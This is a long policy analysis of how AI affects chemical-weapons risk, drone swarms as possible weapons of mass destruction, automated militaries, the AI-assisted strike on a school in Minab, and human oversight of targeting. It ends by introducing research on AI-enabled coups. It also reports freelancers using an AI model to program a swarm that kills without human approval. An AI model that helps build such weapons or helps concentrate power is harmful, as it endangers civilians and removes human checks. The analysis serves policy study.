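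Automated laboratories could weaken both barriers. A "cloud laboratory" lets a customer send instructions to robots over the internet, and researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have counted 15 organisations that offer this. In principle, a customer could have a complex molecule designed and made without touching a chemical, and inspectors who look for suspicious purchases would see only part of the activity. However, the laboratory's operator handles all the materials and can record every job, so a careful operator may be better placed than an ordinary supplier to notice a dangerous request. The working group recommends that the OPCW keep a list of the vendors, tell them about the risk, and work out with governments which patterns of use should be treated as suspicious.

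It also describes benefits for inspectors. AI can predict the signal a substance would produce in a laboratory instrument, so analysts could recognise an agent without ever having had a sample. This would help with the agents listed in 2020, about which little is public. AI could also speed up the search for antidotes, which has been slow.

The working group based its conclusions on published research and expert presentations, and did not measure how much AI helps anyone make a chemical weapon. The laboratory trials with novices described in the previous section were all about biology, so there is less direct evidence about chemistry, even though AI companies often set a single safety threshold for both.

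Specialists disagree in the absence of such evidence. Bajema and Zarka expect "incremental gains, not a revolution". They say AI can suggest chemical agents, suppliers and production methods, but large quantities of ingredients remain hard to get, and people making the poison still risk an accident or discovery. Cassandra Simmons-Brown, a senior US defence official, was more alarmed in October 2026, telling a conference in London that AI, automated chemistry and drones are rapidly lowering the barriers (Ministry of Defence's *International experts convene in London to tackle evolving chemical weapons threats*). Bajema and Zarka surveyed experts before the latest AI models and agents existed, which is a reason to give the newer warning some weight. But better chatbots do not remove the obstacles they emphasise, which are mostly physical.

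### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed with biological weapons but took chemical weapons further than any other group without state backing. In *Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) reconstructed its weapons programmes partly from interviews with former members, some of them on death row.

Masami Tsuchiya, the chief chemist of the Aum Shinrikyo cult, had a master's degree, and by the end of 1993 he had made small amounts of the nerve agent sarin. The cult had meanwhile begun building a plant to produce 70 tonnes of it, at an estimated cost of about $10 million to $30 million. The plant leaked, made its workers ill and never ran properly. The cult never made more than a few tens of kilograms of sarin at a time, less than a thousandth of its target.

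Aum Shinrikyo's early attempts to assassinate a rival religious leader failed, and one of the attackers nearly died of the poison. In June 1994 members released sarin at night in Matsumoto, where three judges hearing a case against the cult were staying, and killed eight people. On 20 March 1995 they attacked five trains on the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Jean Pascal Zanders, 1999) puts the number of injured at more than 5,500, though many of those who went to hospital were frightened, not poisoned.

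Money and trained chemists were therefore enough to make a nerve agent and kill people with it, which the cult's biologists never managed with germs. When the study came out, Danzig said that growing bacteria takes a feel for the work, whereas with chemicals, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe" (CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011)). This suggests that AI would have added little to what Tsuchiya could do in a small laboratory. It might add more for a group without a chemist like him, although the biology trials give reason to doubt that a novice with good instructions can do what a trained chemist does.

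Better advice might have prevented some of the cult's other failures and some of its accidents. Its leaders tried to go from a laboratory bench to a large factory in one step, with too few people who knew how to build or run one. An experienced engineer would have told them the plan was unrealistic, and today's AI models probably would too.

An AI adviser could not have fixed Aum Shinrikyo's leadership, because Shoko Asahara, the cult's founder, could have ignored it as easily as a human one. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts*, blame fantastical thinking and a capricious leader for much of the cult's waste. Asahara set impossible goals, and members had good reason to fear bringing him bad news.

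Advice could not have hidden the cult's factory either. Neighbours complained of fumes in July 1994. On 1 January 1995 a newspaper reported that police had found traces of sarin by-products near the cult's compound, and the cult quickly destroyed its stock and disguised the plant as a shrine. In March it rushed to make the sarin for the Tokyo attack because it expected a police raid within days. That batch was impure, and the cult released it crudely. With more time and better planning it would probably have killed more people, so the exposure of its plant may have saved many lives. The police deserve only part of the credit, because they had strong evidence for months but hesitated to act against a religious organisation.

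Danzig and colleagues compare tolerating such groups to playing Russian roulette, since most attempts fail but one may succeed. But an attacker who simply wants to kill has easier options. A month after the Tokyo attack, Timothy McVeigh killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb he built with one accomplice.

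## When drone swarms count as weapons of mass destruction

Timothy McVeigh's truck bomb killed about 13 times as many people as the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, yet arms-control specialists class only the sarin as a weapon of mass destruction. The category has never been defined by the number of deaths. This makes it hard to classify drone swarms, which are groups of drones that coordinate with one another without a pilot for each. They usually carry ordinary explosives, but a large enough swarm could in principle kill thousands of people.

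The phrase "weapons of mass destruction" first referred to ordinary bombs. Cosmo Gordon Lang, the Archbishop of Canterbury, used it in 1937 when speaking about the air raid on Guernica in Spain, according to Defence and Security. The United Nations definition of 1948 excluded ordinary bombs but allowed for future weapons with a comparable destructive effect.

### Why some weapons get a category of their own

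Zachary Kallenborn's *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), a study for the US Air Force, makes the most detailed case for including some swarms. Kallenborn, a consultant on drones and unconventional weapons, finds the UN definition too loose. In 1978 an assassin killed the Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov with one pellet of the toxin ricin. A handgun would qualify as a weapon of mass destruction if it only had to be as destructive as that pellet.

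Kallenborn asks why governments treat weapons of mass destruction differently from other weapons. They can easily kill very large numbers of people, their users cannot reliably spare civilians, and they do harm by unusual means, such as disease or radiation, that call for special protection. Many people also find them uniquely horrible.

Kallenborn argues that a swarm can pass any threshold of scale, because an attacker can always add drones. *In Defense of 'WMD'* (Kallenborn, 2020) suggests a rough minimum of 1,000 drones, each carrying a hand grenade's worth of explosive. Together they would carry about 180 kilograms, less than half of what a single 2,000-pound aircraft bomb contains. The swarm would be deadlier than the bomb only because each drone could fly its charge to a person, whereas most of a bomb's blast hits nobody. If half the drones killed one person each, the swarm would kill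 500 people, and an attacker would need at least 180,000 drones to kill the 90,000 or more who died at Hiroshima.

The obvious reply is that rifles scale too. Kofi Annan, then UN secretary-general, wrote in 2000 that small arms could well be described as weapons of mass destruction because of the carnage they cause. Like small arms, drones have so far killed many people gradually. They inflict up to 90 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Week's *A killer robot revolution*, but they do so a few soldiers at a time.

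The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted by Kallenborn, argues that autonomous weapons become weapons of mass destruction "because you can launch as many as you want". A thousand rifles need a thousand people to fire them. Piloted drones have the same limit, since even the smallest can take up to six people to control and maintain, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*. Only a swarm that picks its own targets would let a handful of people kill thousands. The argument therefore depends more on autonomy than on the number of drones.

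### Whether swarms can spare civilians

Kallenborn counts only armed, fully autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction, meaning swarms that move and choose targets by themselves. If a person approves each target, a swarm is morally no different from any other long-range weapon. Without that person, software has to tell a rifle from a rake and recognize when a soldier is wounded. Viveros Álvarez (2024) goes further in *Drone Swarms as Weapons of Mass Destruction*, arguing that swarms of thousands are inherently indiscriminate because no operator could meaningfully control them. Mistakes could also spread, so if one drone misidentified a school bus as a target and shared that error with the others, they might all start attacking school buses.

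The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks machines could eventually distinguish civilians from combatants better than soldiers do. A robot has no fear or anger, may have better sensors, and can hold its fire even at the risk of being destroyed. Kallenborn accepts that this may happen but expected it to take a long time. He wrote for the Modern War Institute that reliable discrimination might need nearly human-level AI. That objection is weaker now than it was in 2020, but recognition is still difficult from a small, fast drone, and a Chinese swarm manufacturer admits to trouble with small targets in cluttered surroundings.

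This criterion would also exclude a swarm if its recognition software became good enough, even though that would make it more dangerous to anyone its owner wanted dead. A poor ability to tell civilian from military targets is a reason to ban a weapon, but a bad measure of how many people it could kill.

### Defence and horror

Swarms clearly fail Kallenborn's test of unusual means, since their bombs and bullets work in the ordinary way. Nets, walls and closed doors can stop a small charge, and jamming can break up a swarm that relies on radio. The cost of defending a whole country is a separate question. But weapons of mass destruction have never been defined by the lack of a defence against them. Nobody could shoot down the V-2 rockets that Germany fired at London in 1944, yet they were conventional weapons. Chemical weapons count as weapons of mass destruction even though gas masks work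 well against many of them.

Horror explains the ban on gas better than its death toll does. Gas caused more than 1.3 million casualties in the First World War, but only about 7 per cent of them died. Artillery killed far more people, yet governments did not ban it. Drones that hunt individuals might provoke a revulsion similar to that caused by gas. *Slaughterbots*, a short film that Russell helped make in 2017, shows tiny drones using facial recognition to kill students and politicians, and it had more than 70 million views by the end of 2018. But years of drone killings in Ukraine have not led to a ban.

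People argue over whether drone swarms are weapons of mass destruction because the label has practical effects. The treaties on outer space and the seabed forbid stationing such weapons there but don't define the term, so they would apply to any swarm that qualified. The type of weapon used can also affect public support for war. In a 2012 Washington Post poll, 17 per cent of Americans supported military intervention in Syria, but 63 per cent would if its government used chemical weapons on its own people. A numerical limit on swarms would be easy to evade, as Kallenborn concedes, because a state barred from swarms of more than 1,000 drones could build one of 999.

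Scale seems the best of these tests if it measures how many people a few attackers could kill in one operation. Today's swarms would not meet it, but a large autonomous swarm aimed at civilians would. Kallenborn compares such swarms to chemical weapons and perhaps the smallest nuclear weapons, though not to a bomb that destroys a city.

### One drone for every person on Earth

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a much larger swarm. They write that one large hangar could hold enough insect-sized lethal autonomous drones to target every living person, so someone might build them "quickly and secretively".

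The note behind this claim contains an arithmetical error. It puts each drone, the size of a large beetle, in a box of 4 by 4 by 2 centimetres and gives the volume as 16 cubic centimetres, when it is 32. Ten billion boxes would therefore take up 320,000 cubic metres, not 160,000, and would not fit in the example hangar, which measures 76 by 180 by 19 metres and holds about 260,000. Eight billion boxes, roughly one for each living person, would take up 256,000 cubic metres and barely fit.

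The claim holds easily for slightly smaller drones. Eight billion devices of 10 cubic centimetres each, about two teaspoons, would fill 80,000 cubic metres, the volume of a building 100 metres long, 80 metres wide and 10 metres high. So MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that storage space would not be an obstacle.

Volume was never the main constraint. MacAskill and Moorhouse say engineers can already build agile winged drones the size of a bumblebee, and cite a robot from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It weighs less than a gram and has hovered for about 17 minutes, but it gets its power through a wire because it cannot yet carry a battery. The Black Hornet, a larger reconnaissance helicopter that British troops flew in Afghanistan, ran on a battery. It weighed about 16 grams and could fly for about 25 minutes at roughly 20 kilometres an hour, a range of some 8 kilometres in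 still air. It carried cameras but no explosive, and a strong wind would stop it.

Somebody would have to carry drones with that range to within a few kilometres of everyone on Earth. If they were as dense as water, 8 billion of them would weigh 80,000 tonnes, about 700 loads for a large cargo jet. Each drone would then have to find its target, who would probably be indoors, and get past a door or window that it is too light to break.

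Practical weapons need far more room. A 40-foot shipping container from the American company DZYNE holds up to a hundred attack drones, according to StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2026). That is about two-thirds of a cubic metre per drone. The drones can fly 80 to 150 kilometres with a little over 2 kilograms of payload, according to HuffPost Greece's *Φονικά σμήνη ιπτάμενων ρομπότ*. Eight billion of them would need 80 million containers, with a total volume of about 67,000 of the buildings described above.

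The claim is more worrying for a single city. A million devices of 10 cubic centimetres each would take up only 10 cubic metres, and their short range would matter less if the attacker were already nearby. Each device would still need a working battery, a warhead and a way to find people, and no existing device of that size has all three.

### How many drones factories can make

Industry is still far from making billions of drones, judging by Ukraine, the best-documented mass producer. Its National Security and Defence Council said in January 2026 that more than 160 companies could make over 8 million first-person-view drones a year, which pilots steer through the drone's camera, according to *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026). In November Yegor Firsov, a former member of parliament now in the army, expected 8 to 9 million in 2026 (UA.News' *Ukraine could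 produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026)). President Zelensky put the total for all drones at 10 million a year and wants 20 million, as TechRadar's *L'Ukraine veut produire jusqu'à 20 millions de drones* reports.

Independent analysts are more cautious, estimating about 4 million drones in 2025 and 5 or 6 million in 2026, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine says allied billions could unleash the largest drone production*. Some official figures describe capacity, which factories short of money or parts may not use. But the defence ministry said in October that it had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 (The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026)). Unless the ministry is buying a larger share of what factories make, the analysts' estimate of growth looks too low.

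Even at 10 million a year, building 8 billion drones would take 800 years. Much faster production may be possible, since factories make more than a billion smartphones a year, and a smartphone is more complicated than a toy drone. But an industry of that size has suppliers, workers and power stations, so its factories would be much harder to hide than finished drones in a hangar.

An attacker would also likely need more than one drone per victim. By July, the Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that drones had helped to kill or badly wound about 167,000 Russian soldiers in 2026, a figure that outsiders cannot easily check. If Ukraine made 3 to 5 million drones in that half-year, it made about 18 to 30 for each of those soldiers. This ratio does not translate directly to an attack on a city, because many of the drones were scouts, attacked equipment or were still in storage, and unprepared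 civilians would be easier targets than soldiers, who hide and shoot back.

### The largest swarms so far

Drone light shows give a misleading impression of what swarms can do. Intel flew 100 drones together in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018, and shows have since passed 10,000. Kallenborn cites Intel's flights as evidence that swarms scale easily, but Intel's drones followed preplanned paths and did not communicate with one another. They were not a swarm by Kallenborn's own definition, which requires members to change their behaviour in response to one another.

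Real swarms are much smaller. In a 2016 test, the US Department of Defense released 103 tiny unarmed drones over California. In March 2026, Chinese state television showed the Atlas system, in which one operator can control up to 96 drones and a truck launches one every three seconds (Report's *China unveils 96-unit Atlas drone swarm system* (2026)). In the test, the system picked out a command vehicle among three similar-looking targets. Al Bayan's *200 طائرة في شبكة واحدة… الصين تفتح باب "الحرب الآلية"* describes another Chinese demonstration, in which more than 200 drones under one operator kept working when jamming cut their links to the operator. That August, a Chinese team set a record for underwater drones with a swarm of 116 in a pool (Hively's *A Chinese team made a big splash with a drone swarm* (2026)).

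Armies outside China practise with smaller swarms. Military Times' *No sound of silence* (2026) describes an exercise in Lithuania in which American and allied soldiers used tens of drones at a time. Swarms in combat are smaller still. Israel used one in Gaza in 2021 to track down rocket teams, and the Ukrainian company Swarmer reportedly had its first success in September 2025, when a single operator controlled one scout and two bombers. The Straits Times reports that Swarmer has tested swarms of up to 25 drones.

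China Electronics Technology Group, whose logo appears on the Atlas launch vehicle, warned in September that hundreds of drones flying together look impressive but are not necessarily effective in combat, according to Liang (2026), in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*. It said that swarms of identical drones were mature, but that mixed swarms and operations across air, land and sea were not. This caution carries some weight because Chinese state media might be expected to exaggerate.

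### What faster research would change

AI research could supply most of the missing software, including target recognition, navigation without satellite signals, and coordination. Kallenborn thought the main limit on a swarm's size was managing the information its drones exchange, which is a computing problem. HuffPost Greece reports that an executive at Shield AI, an American company that sells drone-piloting software, says its product raised the share of drones hitting their targets in Ukraine from one in ten to ten in ten. This is a sales claim and probably describes favourable conditions, but even half that improvement would greatly reduce the number of drones an attacker needs. The software is also spreading beyond large companies. Russian freelancers used the AI model Claude to program a combat swarm that selects targets and detonates without human approval, according to Tom's Hardware's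 *Russian freelancers use Claude to program autonomous combat drone swarm*.

Physics limits the range and lethality of tiny drones. Air resistance takes a larger share of a drone's power as its wings or rotors shrink, a small battery holds little energy, and a small charge must explode very close to its victim. AI might find better battery materials, but someone would still have to test them and build the factories. Larger drones could carry tiny ones part of the way, but they would give defenders bigger targets.

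Kallenborn says in *Swarming Drones* that swarms need a strong industrial base, which suggests that large states will have dangerous ones long before terrorists do. Drone production could grow quickly in the industrial explosion that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect. If output started at 10 million drones a year and doubled annually, the cumulative total would pass 8 billion during the tenth year. The hangar scenario therefore needs better batteries and a transformed economy as well as clever software.

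### Killing selected people

If the software became so good that a swarm killed only the people its owner had chosen, the swarm would seem like an improvement on a nuclear weapon that kills everybody in a city. Children and bystanders might live, and there would be no fallout.

But the same precision removes reasons not to attack. Fallout drifts, epidemics return to the country that started them, and a ruined city is worth little to a conqueror. Plans for a neutron bomb, a small nuclear weapon designed to kill mainly by radiation and do less damage to buildings, set off protests in Western Europe in the late 1970s. Critics said governments would be more willing to use it, and President Carter postponed production in 1978.

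A selective weapon could easily be more dangerous than a bomb that governments are afraid to use, because it is more likely to be used. If a bomb would kill a million people and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being used each year, its expected deaths are 1,000 a year. A selective weapon that would kill 50,000 people but has a 1 in 20 chance of being used each year would cause 2,500. The selective weapon would still be less dangerous than one that would kill all 8 billion people, which would cause 8,000 expected deaths a year even at odds of one in a million and would leave nobody to rebuild.

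Genocide also requires selective killing on a mass scale. In Rwanda in 1994, the organisers needed well over 100,000 people to take part in killing at least half a million, most of them Tutsi, in about 100 days. Many of the killers had to be persuaded or threatened. A government with an autonomous swarm would not have to persuade or threaten people into killing, and it could use the swarm against a minority or political opponents in peacetime, when the laws of war do not apply. Viveros Álvarez points out that this would be a crime against humanity, a category that includes any widespread or systematic attack on civilians. Such an attack would be illegal even if the swarm did not count as a weapon of mass destruction.

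## Automated militaries

A drone swarm that chose its own targets would still need people to plan its operations, charge its batteries and repair its launchers. In an automated military, machines would do most of that work too. Armies have automated some kinds of work much more than others. The table sorts the degrees of automation by the work people still do.

| Degree | Machines | People | Cases by late 2026 |
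|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Sort intelligence, rank targets, suggest weapons | Approve every attack | Maven, a US targeting system |
| Assisted attack | Steer towards a target that a pilot has picked | Find and pick the target | Many drones in Ukraine |
| Independent attack | Find, pick and attack targets | Choose the place and time | Israel's Harpy and, reportedly, Russia's V2U |
| Automated military | Do most of the fighting, planning and supply | Set the aims | None |

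Armies don't adopt these degrees of autonomy in order. The Harpy could attack radars by itself decades ago because a radar reveals its position by transmitting. Finding a camouflaged gun in a village is much harder, and armies with far newer technology still mostly leave that to people.

### Drones in Ukraine

Most drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine have little autonomy. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper by a former US army aviation officer, reports that all of these drones still need at least one pilot. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and is recruiting more.

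AI helps mainly with the last stretch of a drone's flight. Jamming often cuts the radio link near the target, so engineers have added software that keeps the drone flying towards the target the pilot selected. Steckler cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, though the strikes remain imprecise. One Ukrainian company sells a guidance module for $300. If that module raised a $500 drone's chance of reaching its target from 15 to 75 per cent, the cost per successful arrival would fall from about $3,300 to $1,100.

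Choosing targets is harder. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, says automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). A growing number of units use a cheap alternative to autonomy, connecting the pilot to the drone by fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot disrupt.

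### Maven and the school in Minab

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, AI mostly made recommendations, but on a very large scale. The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals to identify possible targets and recommend weapons. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in the first 38 days.

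Steckler quotes an official's estimate that staff could process fewer than 100 targets a day before Maven's image recognition and 1,000 with it. Adding Anthropic's Claude raised the figure to 5,000. The campaign averaged about 340 strikes a day, so something other than targeting speed must have limited it, perhaps a shortage of aircraft, munitions or targets worth hitting. Steckler points out that counting strikes was also a poor measure of success in Vietnam.

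On the first day, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the details come from officials who spoke anonymously.

The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and American databases still listed it as a base. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, relaying Bloomberg's reporting, says an analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The officials also blame rushed planning, cuts to civilian-protection staff, and personnel who expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence.

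People disagree about how much of this was AI's fault. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data and there is no evidence its software was at fault (Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*). Former military officials blamed people rather than AI. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, but the retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision (EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026)).

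These accounts are compatible. People failed to update the record, and nothing published shows that software ordered the strike. But staff who prepare a thousand targets in a day have less time to notice a playground in a satellite photograph, and some of them relied on a system that did not detect it. Palantir has since built tools that re-check intelligence and flag inconsistencies, which suggests that better software could have caught the error.

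### American, Chinese and Russian plans

The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026 to bring together the armed forces' scattered drone programmes. It should begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to a memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Its approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of cheap unmanned systems "while winning the cost exchange".

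The command would be a headquarters run by people. Vincent reports that it needs authorisation from Congress. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create it alone, though the special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need a new law.

The US Army's plans come closer to an automated military because they include supply. Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026) lists what the army wants to field by the 2028 fiscal year, including autonomous artillery and combat vehicles, boats that deliver supplies, and machines that clear minefields.

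China displays the largest swarms, but the strategist Peter Singer has described its AI-powered military logistics as "nascent". Chinese military writers have nevertheless thought about full automation for years. *The Singularity Warfare* (2025), which draws on their work, quotes a forecast that soldiers may eventually leave the fighting to machines and only "occasionally intervene".

Russia develops weapons by using them. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that Russia's V2U drone could search for and choose targets by itself, which is hard to reconcile with Steckler's finding that every drone still needs a pilot. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) compares how the United States, Russia and China buy military AI, partly using data on strikes by Russia's Lancet attack drone. Ruzic argues that shortages push America's rivals towards choices that make their weapons deadlier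 than those of better-funded Western forces. That is plausible for cheap attack drones, but a whole automated army would need a great deal of computing power, and a shortage of it would be a disadvantage.

### Numbers, skill and speed

RAND researchers examined how AI could change warfare in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026). The four competitions are quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence.

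For quantity against quality they use a rule that the engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out during the First World War:

*fighting strength = q × N²*

Here *N* is the number of aircraft and *q* the effectiveness of each. *N* is squared because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* gives RAND's example, in which 300 excellent aircraft meet 950 simple ones. If each excellent aircraft is nine times as effective, its side has a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000. The simple side has 950², or 902,500, and wins with about 300 aircraft left. The ratio of nine comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51. The researchers doubt that quality can give a bigger advantage against a capable opponent.

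A crewed Chinese J-20 might cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter, so 950 robots would cost about two-thirds as much as 300 crewed aircraft. But Lanchester's rule assumes that every aircraft can fire at any enemy. If the battle broke up into separate duels, strength would be only *q × N*, and matching the 300 crewed aircraft would take 2,700 robots, at nearly twice the cost. Real battles fall somewhere between these two cases, so numbers will often beat quality, but not always.

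Automation also lets armies copy skill. A Ukrainian pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective, so training 50,000 takes some 12,500 person-years. If software flew as well as the best pilot, an army could give every drone that ability by copying a file. Armies could store unmanned aircraft for years, like missiles, because no pilots would have to stay in practice.

Copies of the same software also share its weaknesses. An enemy who found a disguise that fooled one drone could fool them all until engineers changed the software. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that the Chinese army already trains for this under the name "counter-AI warfare". Troops learn to alter how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed false data into an opponent's systems.

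Faster planning would help even a force that still relied on soldiers. The CSIS think-tank report *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* says AI cuts decision times from days to minutes. It recommends replacing large headquarters, whose design dates back to Napoleon, with small staffs supported by AI, partly because an enemy can easily disrupt the large ones. But forces would still have to wait for trucks and ammunition before they could carry out a plan.

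Finally, an army of machines loses fewer people. Its commanders can take risks they would not take with soldiers, and its government can keep fighting without the grief and protest that casualties bring. This clearly helps a country under attack, but it also removes a reason for a government not to attack another country.

### Hiding, command and computer security

AI makes it easier to find things on a battlefield, but the RAND researchers expect it to help with hiding too. They describe "fog of war machines", software that would direct decoys, send fake radio traffic and time troop movements for gaps in satellite coverage. As support, they cite the fact that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. This is weak support by itself, since armies do not need perfect solutions and approximate ones often work well. Their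 better argument is that even a superintelligent system cannot analyse information its sensors never collected.

RAND's researchers expect armies to keep "mission command", in which senior leaders set the goals and local units decide how to reach them. They do not expect AI to produce a single machine general or swarms that decide everything for themselves, because headquarters and units at the front each know things the other does not. An automated force would therefore have to let its machines make local decisions, especially where jamming cut them off.

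The researchers are more hopeful about computer security, because AI could write programs with fewer flaws for attackers to exploit. But the surge in newly discovered flaws during 2026 shows how much old software still needs repair, and the AI systems themselves become targets. Intruders in an ordinary army's network can steal plans or block messages, but in an automated army's network they might be able to stop the army or command it.

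### Eight barriers

The RAND researchers think exploiting AI will be as much an organisational problem as a technical one. Steckler's paper helps explain why. It sorts the obstacles to autonomous drones in the US armed forces into eight groups, and better AI would remove much of only the technical group. The best recognition software that fits on a small drone performs about 30 per cent worse than laboratory versions, because the drone cannot carry enough computing power. More efficient models would narrow that gap. Data might remain scarce, since no army has recordings of future battlefields comparable to the 500,000 hours of driving in a dataset from Waymo, the driverless-taxi company.

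Testing would get shorter but not disappear. The US Navy's Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, flew about a year after its 2012 contract but was not cleared for operations until 2019. Simulation could save some of that time, but a machine that makes more decisions has more ways to fail. Ukraine has cut approval times from a year or two to as little as two weeks, but mostly for cheap, remotely piloted drones that soldiers stop using if they don't work.

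Integration, or fitting a new system into ordinary units, would also become only partly easier. Smarter drones take less skill to operate, and software could keep hundreds of them from colliding. But software could not fix the catapults in Ukraine that break after about twenty launches, and it could not make people trust it. In 2024 the captain of an American warship fighting Yemen's Houthi militants delayed installing an AI update because of doubts about using it in combat.

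AI could take over some bureaucratic paperwork, but it could not fix the divided authority that causes the worst delays. The Pentagon launched its Replicator programme in 2023 to field several thousand autonomous systems within two years, but had delivered only hundreds by the deadline. Officials blamed borrowed budgets and split responsibilities.

Better AI would do very little to change military culture or politics. The army spent more than a decade pairing Apache helicopters with the ageing Shadow drone, and was still publishing papers praising the pairing months after announcing the programme's end. Congressional committees have repeatedly stopped the air force from retiring its Global Hawk drone.

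The industrial barrier would fall only if AI ran factories as well as drones. Chinese companies hold over 80 per cent of the world drone market, and one manufacturer told Steckler that building drones in the United States costs "literally 100 times" more, because American rules limit the use of Chinese parts. One exception is SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps fifteen employees, which won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for an attack drone copied from an Iranian design. American forces were using the drone in combat within a year.

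Human oversight differs from the other barriers because armies choose to keep it. Better AI would not remove it, but would increase the speed armies give up by keeping it. American pilots in Iraq in the early 2000s reported waiting five minutes for permission to fire, and pilots in Afghanistan in the late 2010s reported waiting up to an hour. With similar delays, a machine that could act within a second would spend nearly all its time waiting for permission.

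Steckler expects that a total war against an equal opponent would remove political and bureaucratic obstacles quickly and cultural ones more slowly. Building factories and integrating new weapons would still take time, perhaps more than the war allowed. If research went ten times faster in peacetime, new designs might therefore arrive faster than the Pentagon could use them. This conclusion applies best to a large, old military. A state that built an automated military from scratch would not face opposition from helicopter pilots or pressure to protect shipyard jobs, but it would still need factories.

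### A person in the loop

Military writers distinguish a person "in the loop", who approves each attack, from a person "on the loop", who watches the machine and can stop it. Many governments and campaigners want to require "meaningful human control" over attacks. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is a looser standard, and Steckler thinks the looseness is deliberate.

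Human approval of a target means little if the reviewer has no time to think. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but if 100 officers shared the work and each spent 12 hours on reviews, every target would get more than an hour of review. With five officers, each target would get less than four minutes. The number of reviewers therefore matters as much as the speed of the software, which is why the cuts to civilian-protection staff before the Minab strike are important.

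Israeli intelligence officers told *+972 Magazine* in 2024 that they had spent about 20 seconds checking each person whom an AI system called Lavender had marked for attack in Gaza, mostly to confirm that the target was male. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts examined every target independently.

Time to review a target is not enough if the reviewer has only the information the machine used. An officer who spent an hour checking the Minab target against the main database would have found the same outdated entry. A useful check needs separate information, such as a recent photograph, and a reviewer who can refuse without being punished.

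People also tend to trust machines that are usually right. In 2003, during the Iraq war, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft that the system had mistaken for missiles, killing three airmen. But people make mistakes under pressure too. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Some of the crew thought it was descending to attack, although the ship's computer correctly showed it climbing.

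The case for human approval therefore cannot depend on people being more accurate than machines. Steckler argues instead that weighing civilian deaths is a moral decision, that somebody has to answer for it, and that governments that hand it to machines will probably use force more readily. Steckler accepts full autonomy for tasks such as intercepting a missile on its way to a city, but admits that the line between defence and attack is blurred, as when a Ukrainian unit attacks to push back an invader.

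*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) approaches the problem through mission command, NATO's official command philosophy. A commander sets the intent, the rules and the acceptable risk, then monitors what happens. People would make the main decisions before the fighting, when they still have time. A commander could, for example, forbid any attack within 200 metres of a school, though this rule would not have saved the children in Minab, because the database did not show a school there. Mission command would make it clearer who was responsible, and it would work for drones that jamming had cut off from their operators.

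### Soldiers who can refuse

Like the organisers of a genocide, people who plot a coup have so far needed others to carry out their orders. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to take power from the Soviet president Mikhail Gorbachev, elite troops did not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this protection. The paper is about future systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber attack.

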